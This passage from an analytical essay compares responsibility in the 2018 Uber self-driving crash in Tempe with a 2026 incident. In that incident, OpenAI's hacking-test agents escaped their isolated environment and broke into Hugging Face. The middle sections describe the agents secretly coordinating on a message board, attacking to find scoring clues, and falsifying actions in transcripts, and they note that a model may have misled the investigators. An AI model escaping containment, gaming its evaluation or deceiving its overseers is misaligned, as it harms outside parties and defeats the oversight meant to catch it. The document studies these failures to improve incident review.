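A two-party model also leaves out the people who set up the test. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it listed several contributing factors. Uber's test division had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little about *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Arizona's transport department had done too little to oversee testing. Herzberg had crossed away from a crosswalk, and drugs may have impaired her judgement. Uber had also turned off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash.

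Which groups could have prevented the death depends on which options we allow. If we allow calling off the drive, then the operator, Uber, Arizona and Herzberg could each have prevented the death alone. There is no responsibility void, and each gets a Shapley share of 1/4, so the shares don't help a reviewer decide where to start. If we assume that the drive would go ahead, most safeguards would only have made the death less likely, and only Herzberg could certainly have prevented it, by not crossing. A criterion that requires certainty would identify only the victim, so reviewers of this crash need one based on risk.

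| Party | What it could have done | Role according to the NTSB | Received a recommendation | Prosecuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | watched the road | probable cause | no | **yes** |
| Uber's test division | kept more safeguards, or not tested | contributed | **yes** | no |
| Herzberg | crossed elsewhere | contributed | no | no |
| Arizona | restricted testing | contributed | **yes** | no |
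| Federal road safety regulator | possibly required safety plans | not in the probable cause statement | **yes** | no |
| Association of state vehicle regulators | nothing directly | not in the probable cause statement | **yes** | no |

The NTSB asked Uber to finish building a safety management system and asked Arizona to require companies to submit a plan for managing risk when they apply to test. The federal regulator's reply, NHTSA (2020), quotes a recommendation that anyone testing automated vehicles be required to submit a safety self-assessment. The association of state regulators could not have prevented Herzberg's death, but it could tell the other states what had happened. To find recipients like this for recommendations, a reviewer has to ask who could prevent the next crash, perhaps in another state with another company's car.

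In March 2019 prosecutors said they saw no basis for criminal charges against Uber. But in 2020 a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people often blame an automated system's failure on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over it. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

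The description fits Tempe only partly, because the operator had a real chance to prevent the death. But the NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and Uber was much better placed to reduce that complacency. Listing every party that could have prevented the crash makes Uber harder to overlook, though it wouldn't have stopped a prosecutor from charging only the operator.

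### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products so that the results would show the models' full abilities, and it relied on an isolated environment to contain the agents. A technical report by OpenAI describes how the agents reached the internet through an internal software download service made by JFrog. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

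METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, sent two staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to look for clues about how the test was scored. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July.

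Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on earlier warnings. The table shows who could still have prevented the break-in at each point, according to OpenAI's account.

| Date in 2026 | Who could still have prevented it | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| about 26 May | OpenAI | An internal team had seen an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access. |
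| 27 June | OpenAI | Responders had traced suspicious network activity to the test and knew about a message board. On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI | Responders had found that someone had taken administrator control of the download service. OpenAI fixed the flaw they had found and restarted the tests. |
| 8–10 July | OpenAI, and perhaps Hugging Face | OpenAI reports no alert in these days. |
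| 11–13 July | nobody, though both companies could still limit the damage | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and locked the agents out on 13 July. |

OpenAI could have prevented the break-in on its own at any point before it began, by not running the test. If we treat the company as one party, the analysis ends there and isn't much use to anyone trying to repair the company's procedures.

Dividing OpenAI into groups is more informative. OpenAI reports that when the tests restarted, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. Some staff did know about the board. If they couldn't stop the tests, different people had the knowledge and the authority, as when D's test results showed which of P's settings was safe. On the test that pools a coalition's knowledge, the minimal responsible coalition would be the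 staff who knew and the leaders who could act.

This suggests giving authority to the people who receive the warnings. As part of its plan, OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if its monitors page them about a severe problem and they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. But the leaders did know about the administrator-level break-in, which was a reason for caution whether or not they knew about the messages.

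Companies outside OpenAI had much less power to prevent the harm. JFrog could have fixed the flaws in its software, but it learned of one only on 6 July, and the agents escaped through another flaw. An agent found working credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset. The account holders, who may never have met, could together have closed that route by cancelling the credentials, but the agents might have found other routes. Hugging Face might have noticed the exposed credentials, and it could have fixed the flaws in its systems if it had known of them.

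Some changes would have made the attack less likely without ruling it out. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. METR concluded that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. Removing the impossible tasks would have taken away much of the agents' reason for testing the limits of OpenAI's environment, though it wouldn't have made the environment secure.

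The public record doesn't show whether the on-call staff had the authority to stop the run on 27 June, or what the people who approved the restart had been told. We also can't tell whether stopping the June run would have prevented the attack, since the attack came from tests that began on or after 7 July. Stopping it might have led to a wider inquiry, or OpenAI might have launched the same tests a week later anyway.

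Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but it thinks something outside the agents shut them down. This could have been a machine failure, which would make the shutdown good luck, or a person acting deliberately. If it was a person, a reviewer would want to know what they had noticed a week before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate.

### Evidence of what parties could have done

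To find out who could have prevented a harm, a reviewer needs to know what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Logs can't show this directly, because they record what the parties did.

The division of work after the break-in made it harder to determine which people could have prevented it. METR and OpenAI had agreed that METR's review would not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation or its planned repairs. METR could therefore check what the agents had done, but the answer also depends on what OpenAI's staff knew and decided, and the account of that comes from OpenAI.

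Even the evidence about the agents had gaps. The agents had falsified actions in about 7% of the transcripts that METR reviewed, although all the examples it found were small tests. METR had far too much material to read, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. METR found errors in that analysis and could not rule out that the model had misled it.

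Investigators can learn what an agent could have done by running it again in a similar situation. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to do this with every model involved, read complete transcripts, and interview staff. But METR could not run the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Restricting access to a dangerous model is reasonable, but a company could keep a secure copy for investigators to run under supervision.

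Companies also answer "what if" questions themselves. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have braked for Herzberg more than four seconds before impact. Both companies are advertising their repairs, but their claims also suggest that prevention was technically possible, at least if they could have built the same safeguards earlier. An alert doesn't guarantee prevention, though, since OpenAI's staff received one on 27 June and let the run continue.

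Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a way to collect better evidence from groups of AI agents and robots. Every agent signs each message it sends and cites the earlier messages it is acting on. The system seals the messages into a record that nobody can alter without leaving traces. After an accident, it works out responsibility in three steps:

1. It discards any command whose effect never reached the accident.
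2. It grades the remaining causes, using a version of the Halpern–Pearl definition of actual causation and the Chockler–Halpern degree of responsibility.
3. It re-runs the events with each cause removed, and reports the cause only if the risk of the accident falls by a set amount.

The third step tackles the evidence problem directly, because it tests an alternative course of events instead of guessing at one.

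Audita can also count a failure to act, such as a halt command that a supervisor never sent, if the system had registered a duty to send it. If P, D and H each had a registered duty to take their precaution and none did, each would get the same degree of responsibility as before, 1/2. But if nobody had registered D's duty to build a prompt, Audita would not count D's omission, so whoever writes the list of duties strongly influences the result.

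Audita finds a party culpable only if the party both caused the accident and breached a registered duty. Du and Chen explain why using the example of a malicious insider that issues a harmful command whenever a certain innocent agent sends a message, and behaves well otherwise. The innocent agent's message is a but-for cause of the harm, yet Audita would still clear that agent because it followed its rules.

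Earlier methods mostly asked a language model to read the logs and name a culprit. On one benchmark, the best of them identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2%. Du and Chen report that Audita's error was about a third of this approach's on groups of agents solving mathematics problems. They also tested it on CulpaBench, a set of simulated incidents they built from public records of robot accidents. Audita exactly recovered the responsibility they had built into the incidents and assigned no blame for genuine accidents, while the language models always named someone. These are good results, but the incidents had known answers and suited Audita's assumptions.

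One of those assumptions is that the agents influence one another only through the recorded channel. Du and Chen accept that no auditor working from the record can see influence outside it. At OpenAI, the agents coordinated on a message board they had improvised from a tool meant for something else. Audita's record would have been least complete on that coordination, which is what the reviewers most needed to see. Exact replay also requires models and software that behave identically every time. With other models and software, the method uses statistical estimates, and it can't replay an on-call engineer's decisions at all.

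Collecting evidence also gets harder as more organisations are involved. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, divides deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may govern every agent, several organisations may agree on shared rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. In each case, the deploying organisation can use fewer controls than in the one before.

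The same divisions affect attribution. A company that runs all the agents can order its staff to hand over every log. Several companies need an agreement to share logs, preferably made before anything goes wrong. On the open internet, the victim may not know whom to ask. The Hugging Face break-in began with agents that OpenAI alone governed and spread to companies that had never agreed to take part. The two main companies had to match credentials and account names to confirm they were investigating the same incident.

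### Less formal methods

Reviewers can also use a simpler method than game theory, which Porter and colleagues build on the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor can be an AI system, a person or an institution, and "responsible" can have any of the four senses they take from Hart. The reviewer then draws a diagram of who is responsible for what, and in which sense. An AI system can be a cause and have tasks, but in their framework it can't have duties or be to blame.

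The paper demonstrates the method on an invented fatal collision between a crewless, self-steering ship and a crewed ship. The reviewer first identifies which actors were causes, then considers which of them might also be liable or to blame. The paper also uses the framework to spot diagrams that put too much responsibility on one actor or let another escape it.

At Tempe, this would mean treating "the operator wasn't watching", "the car didn't brake" and "nobody was checking on the operator" as separate occurrences. The operator is responsible for not watching, while Uber's engineers and managers are more responsible for the other two. This is more useful than assigning each party a quarter of the responsibility. But the diagram doesn't show whether a group could have prevented the death by acting together, so a reviewer could still overlook joint power.

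Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), a method that looks more deeply into why people acted as they did. It treats an accident as a failure of control rather than a chain of broken parts. The reviewer maps who supervises whom, from regulators and managers down to operators and machines, and establishes what each was supposed to keep safe. The reviewer then finds out why each party's decisions seemed reasonable at the time, and what in the organisation made them seem so.

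A CAST reviewer examining the decision of 27 June would ask what the on-call staff had learned to regard as normal in a hacking test, whether they had seen the warnings from May, and what they would have lost by stopping the run. A list of preventing coalitions can't answer these questions because it takes each party's options and knowledge as given. It could show that the on-call staff had the power to stop the run, but a reviewer who looked no further might recommend only that they be more careful next time.

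CAST is therefore the better place to start. The coalition method is most useful near the end, when the reviewers have draft recommendations and want to know whether the parties receiving them could prevent a repeat. It can also show which recommendations can substitute for one another, such as D's prompt and H's backup, and which are essential, such as P's overseer.

### Whether blame discourages disclosure

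Naming the parties that could have prevented a harm may make companies less willing to reveal what happened. OpenAI disclosed that staff advised against stopping the run. A reviewer needs that information, but a claimant's lawyer would also look for it. California sued OpenAI less than three months after the company published its technical report, so the next company to have such an incident might publish less.

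In a footnote, METR acknowledges that its investigation might discourage AI developers from inviting outside researchers in future, and that this concern affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing. METR stands by its conclusions and praises OpenAI for being forthcoming, but a reviewer that depends on a developer's invitation still has a reason to be gentle.

The NTSB has less reason to worry. Its investigations have no opposing sides, it does not assign fault, and American law keeps its reports out of civil claims for damages. It also has legal powers to obtain evidence, so it doesn't need to stay on good terms with the companies it investigates. Even without assigning fault, the NTSB plainly named Uber's failures in its report on the Tempe crash and described the company's safety culture as inadequate.

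Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue that people can learn from blame. They agree that an AI system can't be morally responsible, but they think the public's tendency to blame it is informative. If people say they don't understand what the system did, it may lack transparency. Complaints that it overruled people suggest that it has taken too much control from them, and moral condemnation suggests that it has crossed a line people care about.

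Reviewers can use public blame to decide where to begin, but not to determine who could have prevented the harm. If P's customers complained that nobody could stop the agent, reviewers would have good reason to look for a missing overseer or prompt. But customers can't see most of the safeguards. They are unlikely to complain about H's backup, for example, because they may never have heard of H.

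The objection about disclosure is strongest against publishing shares of responsibility. Publishing that P bears 2/3 of the responsibility for the lost records makes a lawsuit more likely without showing P what to change. P can learn what to change from a statement that the records survive only if P assigns an overseer and either D or H provides something for that person to use, although a lawyer could use that statement too. Reviewers can leave out the shares without losing anything they need for prevention.

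Incident reviews can't leave out what each party knew, because a warning that never reached the right person requires a different fix from one that somebody ignored. For serious AI incidents, lawmakers could follow the NTSB's example by requiring companies to give evidence to an independent investigator and keeping the investigator's conclusions out of claims for damages. Victims would still need access to the underlying records, or companies could use this protection to avoid paying them.
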